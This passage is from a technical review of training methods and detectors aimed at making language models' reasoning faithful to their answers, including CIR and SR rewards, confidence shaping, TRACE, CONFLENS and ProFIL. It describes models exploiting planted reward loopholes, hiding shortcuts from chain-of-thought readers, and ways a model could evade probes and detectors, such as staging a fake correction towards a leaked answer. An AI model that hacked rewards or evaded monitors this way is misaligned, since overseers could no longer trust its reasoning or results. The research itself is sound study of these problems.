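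Two models passed less often when reinforcement learning was added after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. MiMo-7B's pass rate fell from 60.1% to 46.3% of items, and Olmo-3-7B's fell from 61.4% to 50.9%. However, a version of MiMo that skipped supervised fine-tuning and had only reinforcement learning passed on 58.7%, close to the base model's 59.3%. Across the twelve models, most failures were incoherent responses rather than cases where the planted argument had no effect. The drop may therefore mean that the models more often corrected the mistake without saying so, not that their answers stopped depending on the text.

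Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, argue that reinforcement learning is what makes models use their reasoning. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked each model to answer again. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 74% to 88% of deletions on five of six tasks, and two DeepSeek-R1 models did so after more than 90% of deletions on school mathematics. Most general-purpose models changed their answers far less often.

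This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two DeepSeek models are smaller models trained to imitate R1's output, without reinforcement learning of their own. The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. On film reviews, where the only answers are positive and negative, o4-mini reportedly changed its answer 88% of the time, even though the review was still in the prompt. Random guessing would have changed it about half the time. Blank or unreadable replies, counted as changed answers, would explain this better than careful reasoning would.

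These studies show that developers can't rely on outcome training to help, but they used different starting models and measured different things, so they don't settle whether it usually does.

### Giving the model good reasoning to start from

If a model's early reasoning is useless, outcome training has little good reasoning to reinforce. The Stanford team tested this explanation on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write out solutions as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these *expert traces*, leaving out the final answers, before running the usual outcome training.

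| Expert traces | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two examples made a clear difference, and adding more than 64 raised CIR only slightly. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without the traces but reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. Both scores kept rising during outcome training, whereas they had fallen without the traces. The same reward can therefore strengthen or weaken the link between reasoning and answer, depending on how the model reasons at the start.

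The traces changed the model's habits, but they also contained methods for solving the puzzles, which probably explain much of the gain in accuracy. The approach requires a stronger model or a person who can already write good solutions.

### Adding the scores to the reward

The team's other remedy uses only the model's own reasoning. It adds one of the two scores to the outcome reward for each rollout:

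reward = outcome reward + α × SR

reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

Measuring CIR at every token would be too slow during training, so it was measured at ten evenly spaced cut-offs. Of the several weights tested, α = 1 and β = 1 gave the best balance.

These weights are large. SR is either 0 or 1, so with α = 1 a wrong answer with self-contained reasoning earns as much as a right answer with vague reasoning. CIR can't exceed 0.69, so with β = 1 a fully correct answer always earns more than a completely wrong one.

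Accuracy still ended up close to that of ordinary outcome training. Three more runs with β = 0.8 gave the same result, although the model without the extra reward improved faster at first. The team didn't repeat the SR runs because of the cost of calling GPT-4o-mini.

Each reward generally raised both scores. A rise in CIR under a CIR reward shows only that the training increased what it rewarded. The rise in CIR under the SR reward is more informative, because that reward never involved cutting the reasoning short. A likely reason is that concrete calculations help both a reader and the model reach the answer. Gains also remained under SR−, so the models weren't simply copying out the question.

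According to a grader model, both rewards led to more concrete steps and explicit calculations than fine-tuning on expert traces did, but less varied wording. Some of the calculations were wrong. In one sample from CIR training, the model multiplied two four-digit hexadecimal (base-16) numbers and got a ten-digit product, which is impossible. It then wrote that 2 in hexadecimal is 8 in decimal.

Neither CIR nor SR reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, and the way GRPO computes advantages helps explain why. If all four rollouts in a group are wrong, they score the same under outcome rewards alone, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Adding CIR values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 changes the advantages to about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, however small that spread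 is. The model then learns to give wrong answers that depend more on the text, since neither reward contains any information about which answer is right.

CIR also rewards a model for delaying its decisive step. Moving that step from 30% of the way through the reasoning to 90% raises CIR from about 0.13 to 0.39, even if the step is the same and everything before it is filler. A model could also raise its CIR by leaving useful information out of the early steps, and *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later found that rewards based on cutting the reasoning short can make it less informative. SR doesn't favor delay, but like other text-level objectives, it doesn't directly require the model to use its reasoning.

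### Dropping a step or changing one

Basu and Chakraborty propose *Contrastive Step Reinforcement*, which drops a randomly chosen step during training instead of cutting off the end of the reasoning. The model earns a reward if its answer changes and a penalty if it doesn't. Unlike CIR, this doesn't reward the model for putting the decisive step late. But it penalises a model for checking its work, since when a solution reaches the same result in two ways, the answer can stay the same after a step is dropped from either one.

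There is almost no evidence that the method works. Basu and Chakraborty trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one pass through 200 school mathematics problems. They report an average reward of −0.141, against −0.343 for training on correct answers alone. The two methods reward different things, so these averages aren't directly comparable, and the researchers didn't measure how much the trained model's answers depended on each reasoning step. They describe the results as preliminary and say larger tests are needed.

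*Causal consistency regularisation* has more extensive results. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, use a small editing model to change an operation in the reasoning, such as a plus sign to a minus sign. They then train the main model to give a different distribution of answers after the edit:

loss = task loss − λ × KL(answers after original reasoning ‖ answers after edited reasoning)

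Training lowers the loss, so the minus sign makes the two distributions more different. The default value of λ is 0.5. The loss is used for supervised fine-tuning rather than as a reward in reinforcement learning, although a similar comparison could provide an auxiliary reward.

Akter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with and without the extra loss term. They measured how often an edit to the reasoning changed an answer that had been correct. The term raised this rate from 22.4% to 85.1%, while accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.5%. The increase is large, but the rate measures nearly the same thing that the loss trains. Kinds of edit not used in training are a better test, and the rate for those was still 64% to 76%. The results are harder to check because the researchers promised to release their code only if a journal or conference accepted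 the paper.

In one example from Akter and colleagues, the reasoning subtracts 8 from 20 and gets 12. When they change the minus to a plus, the ordinary model still answers 12, while the specially trained model answers 28. They take this as proof that the trained model uses its reasoning. That model does follow the text more closely, but, as in Jia and Mu's tests, the ordinary model may have corrected the mistake, and this training would discourage such corrections. Cutting the reasoning short avoids this problem because it removes information without adding anything false.

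## Penalising confidence that comes too early

Like CIR, progressive confidence shaping (May 2026) uses forced answers as a training signal. It favours rollouts whose forced answers start wrong and become right as the reasoning proceeds. It aims to reduce *premature confidence*, which is confidence that is high from the start of the reasoning.

### Scoring the trajectory

The training procedure cuts each rollout's reasoning at six points: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way through. At each point it makes the model answer ten times and records the share of correct answers, c. For a group of eight rollouts, that comes to 480 forced answers per question. The procedure then gives each share a weight and adds them up:

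P = η × (0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀)

new advantage = GRPO advantage − P

The coefficient η sets the strength of the adjustment. Correct answers in the first half raise P and so lower the advantage, and correct answers in the second half do the opposite.

A rollout with the trajectory [0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1, 1] has a weighted sum of 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.09. A rollout that improves gradually, with [0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1], has a weighted sum of 0.11 − 0.79 = −0.68. Subtracting a negative number adds to the advantage, so both rollouts get a bonus. With η = 0.1, the bonus is 0.009 for the first rollout and much larger, 0.068, for the gradual one.

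The weights add up to zero, so a flat trajectory scores zero whatever its level. A rollout whose forced answers are all correct or all wrong therefore gets no adjustment. The method lowers a rollout's advantage only if its early answers were better than its late ones.

Unlike CIR, this score doesn't favour putting the decisive step as late as possible. If the forced answers switch from always wrong to always right, the sum is −0.5 when the switch comes in the first or last fifth of the reasoning, and −0.9 when it comes between 40% and 60%. A model could still use filler to move the decisive step towards the middle.

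The 0% cut-off comes before any reasoning, so apart from sampling noise its value is the same for every rollout on a given question. It therefore has almost no effect on which rollouts training favours, even though it is the most direct test of whether the model had an answer in advance. On questions the model can answer at once, the later cut-offs favour reasoning that briefly leads the model astray. A rollout that stays right throughout scores zero, while one that goes wrong and then recovers, with [1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1], scores −0.4 and earns a bonus.

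Other methods use similar measurements to encourage early answers. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits the reasoning into blocks at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". It forces an answer before and after a block and rewards the block for raising the chance of success. The aim is to keep *cumulative regret* low. This is the gap between the model's chance of success and the best achievable chance, added up over the reasoning. If the best achievable chance is 1 at all six cut-offs, the early rollout above has a regret of 0.3 and the gradual one has a regret of 3.2. This objective therefore favours the early rollout, which gets the smaller bonus under progressive confidence shaping.

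Qu and colleagues wanted models to use their tokens efficiently, and they report accuracy gains two to three times those of ordinary outcome training. *ETR* (2026), which also aims to make reasoning more efficient, rewards early drops in the model's uncertainty more than late ones. Reaching the answer early saves money on tokens, but an overseer who wants the answer to come from the reasoning may have to pay for more tokens.

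### Confidence in which answer?

"Confidence" in this method means agreement with the correct answer, whereas the forced-answer tests described earlier mostly compare each early answer with the model's final answer. This choice was partly for convenience, because many of the training problems have several correct solutions and a program that checks final answers can also check forced answers.

This choice means that a rollout that ends on a wrong answer can still earn a bonus if its forced answers were right for a while. With [0, 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0], for example, the sum is −0.14. The method therefore rewards partial progress as well as gradual confidence. It also misses some premature confidence, because a rollout that commits to a wrong answer immediately and keeps it scores zero, the same as one that never settles on an answer.

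### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

The team argues for penalising early confidence because it tends to accompany bad reasoning. They tested this on four sets of questions: CSQA (common sense), GPQA, logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, and MuSR (which includes short murder mysteries). For this test, they did measure agreement with the model's own final answer. They called a response prematurely confident if the rank correlation between confidence and position in the reasoning was below a threshold, such as 0.4. OpenAI's o3-mini then split the reasoning into single statements and checked each against the question and the earlier statements.

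On CSQA, prematurely confident responses averaged 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for the others. The link also held among correct answers, where 10.0% of prematurely confident responses and 4.8% of the others contained a flaw. For one question, the model had to say what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. It wrote that murder doesn't prevent someone from going to jail and probably causes it, but then chose "go to jail", so its argument didn't produce its answer.

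The link was weaker on the other tasks. On GPQA, prematurely confident responses averaged 2.78 flaws and the others 2.50. On MuSR, the averages differed by at most 0.1, and which group did worse depended on the threshold. On the law-school puzzles, about 94% of responses in both groups had at least one flaw, although the prematurely confident ones had more serious flaws on average (4.75 against 3.71).

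The classification also doesn't separate early confidence from confusion. A low correlation can mean that the model was confident throughout, or that its confidence jumped up and down because it was confused. Confused reasoning would contain more mistakes. So these results support using the confidence trajectory as a rough sign of poor reasoning, but they don't show that committing early makes the reasoning poor.

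### What the training changed

The team's main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524 by writing (467 + 524) − 55. The easy version used four numbers up to 10 and targets up to 50, and the hard version used four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100. The team also trained models on SciQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on difficult mathematics problems from the DAPO collection. For science and mathematics, they replaced the ten sampled answers with the model's probability for the correct answer, which takes less computation.

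| Test | Model | GRPO alone | With confidence shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| DAPO, hard problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2025, solved in 64 attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7% | 43.3% |

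The gain on hard Countdown is much larger than the others, and part of it probably comes from a bad baseline. The model trained with GRPO alone solved 19.1% of problems in one attempt and only 24.0% in 128 attempts, so its attempts must have been nearly identical. The model trained with confidence shaping solved 81.2% in 128 attempts. The team found that ordinary training can make the reasoning almost disappear. Asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, one model wrote a single equation that equals 504, claimed it equalled 406, and then repeated a closing tag dozens of times. Elsewhere, the team reports that ordinary GRPO reaches about 30% accuracy on hard Countdown, which would still leave a gain of about 30 points.

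To find out how much of the gain came from rewarding partial progress, the team applied the adjustment only to rollouts with correct final answers, where agreement with the correct answer is the same as agreement with the model's own answer. This raised accuracy on hard Countdown 24.0 points above GRPO alone, compared with 42.0 points for the full method. More than half of the gain therefore doesn't depend on giving wrong rollouts partial credit.

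The size of the adjustment's effect is harder to explain. The team set η to 0.01 on hard Countdown, which kept P between −0.009 and 0.009. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65, which is hundreds of times larger. The adjustment should matter most when all eight rollouts are wrong and their ordinary advantages are zero, as often happens on hard problems. But in the test that applied the adjustment only to correct rollouts, it does nothing in those groups. Perhaps it prevented an early collapse that was hard to reverse, but the results don't show this.

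Confidence shaping also reduced flawed reasoning. On hard Countdown, the share of responses with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Most of that fall came from higher accuracy, because the checking program counted every wrong final answer as a flaw. Among responses with correct answers, which are more informative, the share fell from 23.5% to 9.2% on the hard version and from 11.2% to 3.1% on the easy one. The flaws included abandoning a correct approach without a good reason, so the easy results also suggest that the model did not learn to frequently leave one and come back to it.

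The gains in mathematics are encouraging but small. The model solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 instead of 11. On another competition, HMMT, it solved five of 30 instead of three, but the team had used HMMT to choose which stage of training to evaluate. Yu and colleagues found that two other rewards based on cutting the reasoning short lowered accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles, but they didn't test this method.

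Only one experiment bears directly on faithfulness. In it, the two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models answered questions that came with misleading hints, such as a wrong answer attributed to an authority. On AIME, the share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 15.2% with GRPO alone to 22.2% with confidence shaping. On GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with awkward numbers, it rose from 5.4% to 8.2%.

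These shares include responses in which the hint didn't change the answer, so they aren't hint acknowledgement rates in the usual sense. A response that mentions the hint and rejects it counts the same as one that admits following it. The team detected mentions with a list of text patterns, which included words like "professor" and, for some hints, a copy of the planted expression. A manual check of 50 flagged responses found that over 95% were real mentions, but it couldn't show how many mentions the patterns missed. The rise suggests that the models became somewhat more open about what was in the prompt, but it provides little evidence about causal reliance.

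### Why outcome rewards don't correct early commitment

Outcome rewards sometimes fail to produce gradual reasoning on their own, even though it makes a model much more accurate. The team explains this with two quantities. *Reasoning utility* is how much more accurate the model is when its confidence grows gradually than when it commits early. *Reasoning accessibility* is how likely the model is to produce gradual trajectories near the start of training. Outcome rewards can reinforce gradual reasoning only if the model sometimes does it and it leads to more correct answers. The Stanford team's experiments with expert traces suggest the same.

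To estimate utility, the team trained one model with η = 1 and another with η = −1, which encourages early commitment, and took the difference in accuracy. They estimated accessibility as the average weighted sum early in training. They then compared four versions of Countdown. The two with three numbers had similar utility, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the one with higher accessibility. The two with four numbers had similar accessibility, and the model ended up less prematurely confident on the easy one, which had higher utility.

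This may explain why hard problems produce more early confidence. As problems get harder, the model less often happens to produce a valid chain of reasoning, so training has less to reinforce. Reasoning's utility rises with difficulty at first, because guessing works less well, but falls again on problems so hard that the model fails whether it reasons or guesses.

Both measurements are flawed because they depend on whether the model is right. A model that never finds the answer has an average score of zero, which looks like low accessibility even if the model never committed to anything. Ordinary GRPO ended with an average of −0.276 on easy Countdown and −0.018 on hard Countdown, and some of that difference must come from its many failures on the hard version. The utility estimate is also skewed because, with η = −1, a rollout loses 0.5 for being right at the end, so the training meant to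 produce early commitment also discourages correct answers. The evidence comes from only four versions of one puzzle, so the account is best treated as a hypothesis.

The team also tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions before any reinforcement learning. The share of prematurely confident responses rose with model size at every threshold, even among correct answers. This is probably because larger models can answer more questions without reasoning, as with Lanham and colleagues' larger model. The team suggests that larger models therefore benefit more from confidence shaping, but on SciQA the middle model gained 2.9 points, less than the smallest (4.1) or the largest (5.8).

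### Which confidence signal to trust

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) had already used forced answers in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to detect reward hacking that the chain of thought doesn't mention. Their detector, TRACE, is based on the premise that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a cheating model should be able to earn the reward after very little reasoning.

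TRACE cuts the reasoning at several points, samples answers that the model is forced to give at each point, and records the average reward they would earn. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this reward plotted against the share of the reasoning kept. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues tested their detector, TRACE, on loopholes they had planted. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the reward program accepted any negative number, and a model learned to solve the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the result. They compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning, and scored both by F1, which combines the share of cheating responses caught with the share of flags that are correct. In one test on the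 disguised answers, TRACE's F1 came close to 1, while the larger model's levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

TRACE works without the correct answer, because it measures whatever the reward accepts, but it needs a working copy of the reward program and many sampled answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for a less demanding signal. Their framework, CONFLENS, estimates the model's confidence after each step of reasoning and again takes the area under the curve. They tried five ways of measuring confidence in three situations: a professor's hint, a correct answer disguised as a question number, and a biased reward that also accepted any multiple of five.

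They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed only with help from the hint or the bias. The table shows how well each signal ranked shortcut responses above faithful ones in mathematics, measured by AUROC, the score Esakkiraja and colleagues used for their probes. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence signal | Professor's hint | Disguised answer | Biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|
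| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Model's judgement of whether the answer will pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| Model's confidence as a percentage | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Entropy of the forced answer (DACS) | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

The probability of the correct answer was the best signal when the prompt leaked that answer in disguise, and the worst when the reward was biased. In one example, a model trained with the biased reward had to find the constant term of an algebraic expression. It correctly found that the term was the sum of 1 and 15, but answered 15, a multiple of five. A detector based on the probability of 16 would register little confidence, although the model may have settled on a multiple of five from the start. Faithful responses end on the correct answer, so they tend to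 score higher than the shortcuts, and the detector usually ranks the two the wrong way round (AUROC 0.100). Someone who knew about the bias could reverse the ranking, but they could also fix the reward.

Asking the model about its confidence worked badly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models hide their confidence when they take shortcuts, but for one of these signals, the low ratings may have been accurate. The prompt asked the model to judge whether its partial reasoning was sound and heading towards a correct solution. If the model was about to copy an answer, that reasoning may well have been poor.

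The researchers' own signal, the Distributional Answer Commitment Score or DACS, avoids specifying an answer in advance. It forces the model to begin its answer and looks at the probabilities pᵢ of all possible next tokens:

confidence = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This is the negative entropy, so it is close to zero when one token is almost certain and more negative when the model is undecided. If one token has a probability of 0.98 and two others have 0.01 each, the value is about −0.11. If four tokens are equally likely, it is about −1.39. The calculation needs no sampling, and CONFLENS with DACS took 0.35 seconds per mathematics question, compared with 3.82 seconds for TRACE.

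DACS was the most consistent of the signals that need only one forced answer, but it uses only the first token of that answer. A model that writes numbers digit by digit could have high confidence in the first digit and low confidence in the rest, and a model that always starts its answer with a minus sign would appear confident before it had worked out the number. Results were also weaker on code, where answers are longer, with DACS scoring 0.637, 0.774 and 0.773 in the three situations. Agreement among sampled answers beat DACS in two of the three mathematics tests, so a developer with enough compute to generate the samples may prefer that method.

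None of these signals can distinguish a model that is taking a shortcut from one that knows the answer. A model that knows a fact will be certain of it at once. This is less common on fairly difficult problems, which both groups of researchers used to test their mathematics detectors. TRACE's developers warn that long reasoning on easy problems can raise the score without any cheating. They also saw models rely less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions, where guessing often earns the reward. Some false alarms are acceptable when the signals are only used for detection, but if they were used as a penalty in training, the model would learn to avoid whatever triggered the false alarms.

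### From detecting shortcuts to training against them

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to create models that take shortcuts, but they didn't train a model to lower its CONFLENS score. They tested whether the score could help reward models, which grade responses. These graders preferred fluent shortcuts. Among the mathematics responses they accepted, the share with correct answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share with faithful reasoning. When the researchers added a sentence warning that a flagged response probably didn't match the model's internal decision, the graders accepted more faithful responses without becoming less accurate. A warning with a numerical probability helped less. Such a grader could supply rewards for training, but the experiment didn't test this.

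Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, came closer to training on a detector. They stopped reinforcement learning before cheating took over, sampled responses with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on those least likely to be shortcuts according to TRACE. To measure real ability, they counted only answers that stayed correct when the hint was wrong.

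On mathematics, this accuracy reached 35.0%, compared with 32.0% when they chose responses at random and 30.5% before fine-tuning. On law-school logic puzzles without a planted hint, where they measured ordinary accuracy, TRACE gave 50.4% and random choice 48.3%. On code, TRACE did slightly worse than random choice, 15.4% against 15.9%, and both were below the model's starting 19.6%. The researchers' own detector, which groups responses by how training on them would change the model, did better on all three tasks. Training on data without loopholes still gave much higher accuracy on mathematics (48.4%) and code (36.5%).

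Reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to find ways past the detector, whereas filtering trains it on a fixed set of responses and so puts less pressure on it to evade detection. TRACE's developers expected that penalising high scores during training would produce models that cheat only once their reasoning is complete, so that answers forced early look innocent, but they did not test this.

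Progressive confidence shaping applies such pressure through reinforcement learning, but its developers didn't plant a loophole in the training, so their results can't show whether a cheating model would stop or adapt. Its two measures of confidence would also fail differently. On Countdown, the reward program marks the forced answers, so if the program were faulty, the measure would show how early the model could earn the reward, much as TRACE does. The version for mathematics and science tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it would miss a model that had learned to answer in multiples of five.

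If the prompt leaked the correct answer, a model could raise its bonus in either version by arguing for a wrong answer in the first half of its reasoning and then "correcting" it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues already caught one response much like this, in which the model reached a wrong number, appeared to notice a mistake, and finished on the leaked answer. TRACE exposed it because the model gave the leaked answer when interrupted early. A penalty on early correct answers would train the model not to give the leaked answer at that point.

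## Discarding reasoning written after the answer is settled

Progressive confidence shaping is meant to change how a model arrives at its answer, while other methods target the text after the answer, which ordinary reinforcement learning tends to lengthen. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found that as accuracy rose during training, models also repeated the answer more and used more checking words after first stating it. GRPO allows this because it reinforces later rechecks in a correct rollout as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

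Most attempts to remove reasoning written after the answer is settled are meant to save computation. *APR* (2026) calls this reasoning the answer-stable tail and penalises it directly. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) adds that a model that keeps checking a correct answer sometimes replaces it with a wrong one. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, also want to make the chain of thought more faithful. Their method, ProFIL (Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning), uses a probe to find rollouts with too much of this reasoning and prevents training from reinforcing them.

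### Teaching a probe to recognise surplus steps

In the first stage, before any reinforcement learning, Parekh and Goyal sample rollouts from the starting model, split the reasoning into steps, and force an answer after each one. The commitment point is the first step at which the forced answer is correct, and every later step counts as surplus. For programming problems, a forced answer counts as correct if the code passes more than half of the tests. For tool use, the commitment point is usually the first complete tool call.

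If the reasoning has T steps and the correct answer is first available at step t, then

surplus ratio = (T − t) ÷ (T − 1)

If the reasoning has 10 steps and the answer is available after step 4, the last six steps are surplus. At most nine could have been, so the ratio is 6/9, or about 0.67. The ratio is 1 if the answer is available after the first step and 0 if it takes all ten.

In one of Parekh and Goyal's examples, a model must work out how far outside a dragon's reach a javelin thrower can stand and still hit the dragon. When interrupted after the first step, the model answers 1,200 feet, the range of the throw. In the second step, it subtracts the dragon's reach of 1,000 feet and gets the correct answer, 200 feet. Only the third step, which restates the answer, is unnecessary. They conclude that their method preserves self-correction by construction.

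That is true only of mistakes made before the first correct forced answer. Suppose the forced answers after each of four steps are right, wrong, wrong and right, perhaps because the first was a lucky guess. The last three steps all count as surplus, including the one that brought the model back to the right answer. Like confidence shaping, the labels also miss a model that settles on a wrong answer immediately and spends nine steps defending it, because that model never reaches a commitment point.

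Forcing an answer after every step is slow, so Parekh and Goyal trained a probe to predict the labels from the model's activations in two layers. The probe's AUROC on held-out rollouts was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the type of task.

### Leaving rollouts out of the update

During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the starting model processes each rollout, and the probe uses the copy's activations to assign each step a surplus score. If the average score reaches a threshold, the training procedure sets the rollout's reward to zero. It then computes the group's advantages as usual and sets that rollout's advantage to zero.

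A group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 would normally have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the probe flags the first, the rewards become 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The second rollout's advantage rises to +1.73, and the two wrong ones get −0.58 each. The flagged rollout would also get −0.58, but ProFIL sets its advantage to zero. ProFIL therefore reinforces the other correct rollout more strongly without pushing the model away from the flagged one, which was correct but long-winded.

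A wrong rollout that the probe flags also gets an advantage of zero instead of the usual negative one. As a result, training may not discourage a failure that *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* describes, in which a model finds the right answer, keeps checking and changes it to a wrong one. All the checking counts as surplus, so the filter may discard the rollout.

The copy and the probe stay frozen so that the model can lower its score only by writing different text. If the probe read the model under training, the model might learn to represent the same surplus text differently. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) had already used a frozen copy this way, with probes that rewarded a model for correcting or retracting its false claims. Goodfire's post of the same name explains that the training signal can't pass through the probe, so the model learns to produce better-scoring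 words rather than activations that fool the probe. In that work, the probes graded the trained model's corrections about equally well from its own activations and from the frozen copy's.

A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it. Models quickly did so in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) when the probe stayed fixed, although in that paper the probe read the model being trained and the training signal passed through the probe. Parekh and Goyal checked for evasion by comparing their probe's scores on new rollouts with labels from forced answers. On programming problems, the probe still ranked every high-surplus rollout above all the others after training.

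The filter requires the frozen copy to read each rollout once. This takes about 0.32 seconds for a programming problem on a single graphics processor, roughly 60% of the time the model's own update takes per rollout. Training the probe takes about two processor-hours for each type of task, compared with about 480 for all eight reinforcement-learning runs. ProFIL needs forced answers mostly before training, while confidence shaping needs them throughout.

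### What the filter changed

Parekh and Goyal tested ProFIL on two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU. The surplus figures are the probe's estimates.

| Task | Model | Test items | GRPO alone | With ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Llama-8B | 131 | 0.267 | 0.076 |
| ToolUse | Qwen-7B | 68 | 0.527 | 0.468 |
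| GSM8K | Llama-8B | 500 | below 0.02 | below 0.02 |
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-7B | 500 | below 0.02 | below 0.02 |

The reported reductions range from 11% to 100%. The 11% reduction was on ToolUse, and with only 68 test items, it could easily be due to chance. The 100% reduction must come from one of the two tasks that had almost no surplus to remove. The main evidence for the method is therefore the result on LiveCodeBench, where the estimate fell by 72%.

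The low figure for MMLU-Redux is surprising because *Reasoning Theater* found a large mismatch on the same questions. Part of the difference may come from that study's much larger models, which tend to settle on their answers earlier. But even random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so forced answers after the first step should produce far more surplus than 2%. The probe may rank steps well but give nearly all of them low scores.

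The same possibility complicates the LiveCodeBench result, because the probe that selected the rollouts during training also measured the improvement. A perfect ranking doesn't rule out a general drift towards lower scores, since halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. Surplus ratios from forced answers, measured before and after training, would be more direct evidence.

The length of the reasoning also raises doubts. If ProFIL had only removed surplus steps, the fall in the ratio from 0.267 to 0.076 would have shortened the text by about a fifth, assuming steps of similar length. The average response shrank by only 4%, from 12,382 to 11,875 characters. Either the model wrote more before reaching the answer, or the probe missed some of the remaining surplus. Writing more before the answer could satisfy the filter without removing any steps. For example, a model that moves its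 six surplus steps in front of the decisive one lowers its ratio from 0.67 to 0 but still writes ten steps.

Better evidence comes from a separate judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not given the probe's scores. It rated 49% of the LiveCodeBench responses as faithful after ordinary GRPO (95% confidence interval 39% to 59%) and 73% after ProFIL (64% to 81%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the judge was given only the text of the responses. Among the high-surplus responses from ordinary GRPO, 72% had a section headed "Approach", "Solution" or "Explanation" that went over the solution again, and after ProFIL none did. A response without such a section may look more faithful even if the model reached its answer in the same way.

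Parekh and Goyal also say that ProFIL preserves or improves accuracy, but on LiveCodeBench this depends on the measure. The highest accuracy with sampled answers rose. When the model always chose its most likely next token, accuracy at the end of training was 18.3% (24 problems), compared with 21.4% (28 problems) for ordinary GRPO. This difference is too small to show harm, but it doesn't support a claim of improvement.

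There is reason to expect some loss from filtering on surplus, because the filter discards correct rollouts more often than wrong ones, and correct rollouts are scarce on hard problems. Under ordinary GRPO, the third of responses with the most surplus were right about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the third with the least. Parekh and Goyal interpret surplus reasoning as a "confidence ritual" that models perform on problems they can solve. Part of the pattern follows from the definition, since a rollout can contain surplus only if a forced answer was correct at some point.

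Their choice of threshold probably makes this worse. They lowered it from 0.5 to 0.2 on LiveCodeBench, saying this would keep the few correct rollouts in the update. But by their formula, a lower threshold discards more rollouts. In one of their simulations, a threshold of 0.28 filtered out 21% of rollouts, while a threshold of 0.5 filtered out 13%.

### Is it enough to penalise length?

A length penalty would take less compute than a probe, so Parekh and Goyal trained a model with one for comparison. On LiveCodeBench, the probe flagged 32.8% of steps as surplus with GRPO alone, 45.8% with the length penalty and 13.0% with ProFIL. (These figures count flagged steps, so they differ from those in the table.) Parekh and Goyal conclude that ProFIL works by recognising when the model has settled on an answer, and that shorter reasoning alone would not have the same effect.

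A length penalty can raise the surplus ratio without adding surplus steps. If a model that writes ten steps and commits to its answer at step 4 drops two of its early steps, it writes eight steps and commits at step 2. Six steps still follow the commitment point, but the ratio rises from 6/9 (0.67) to 6/7 (0.86). The penalty is the same whichever steps the model drops, so training with it may remove useful reasoning and leave the repetition.

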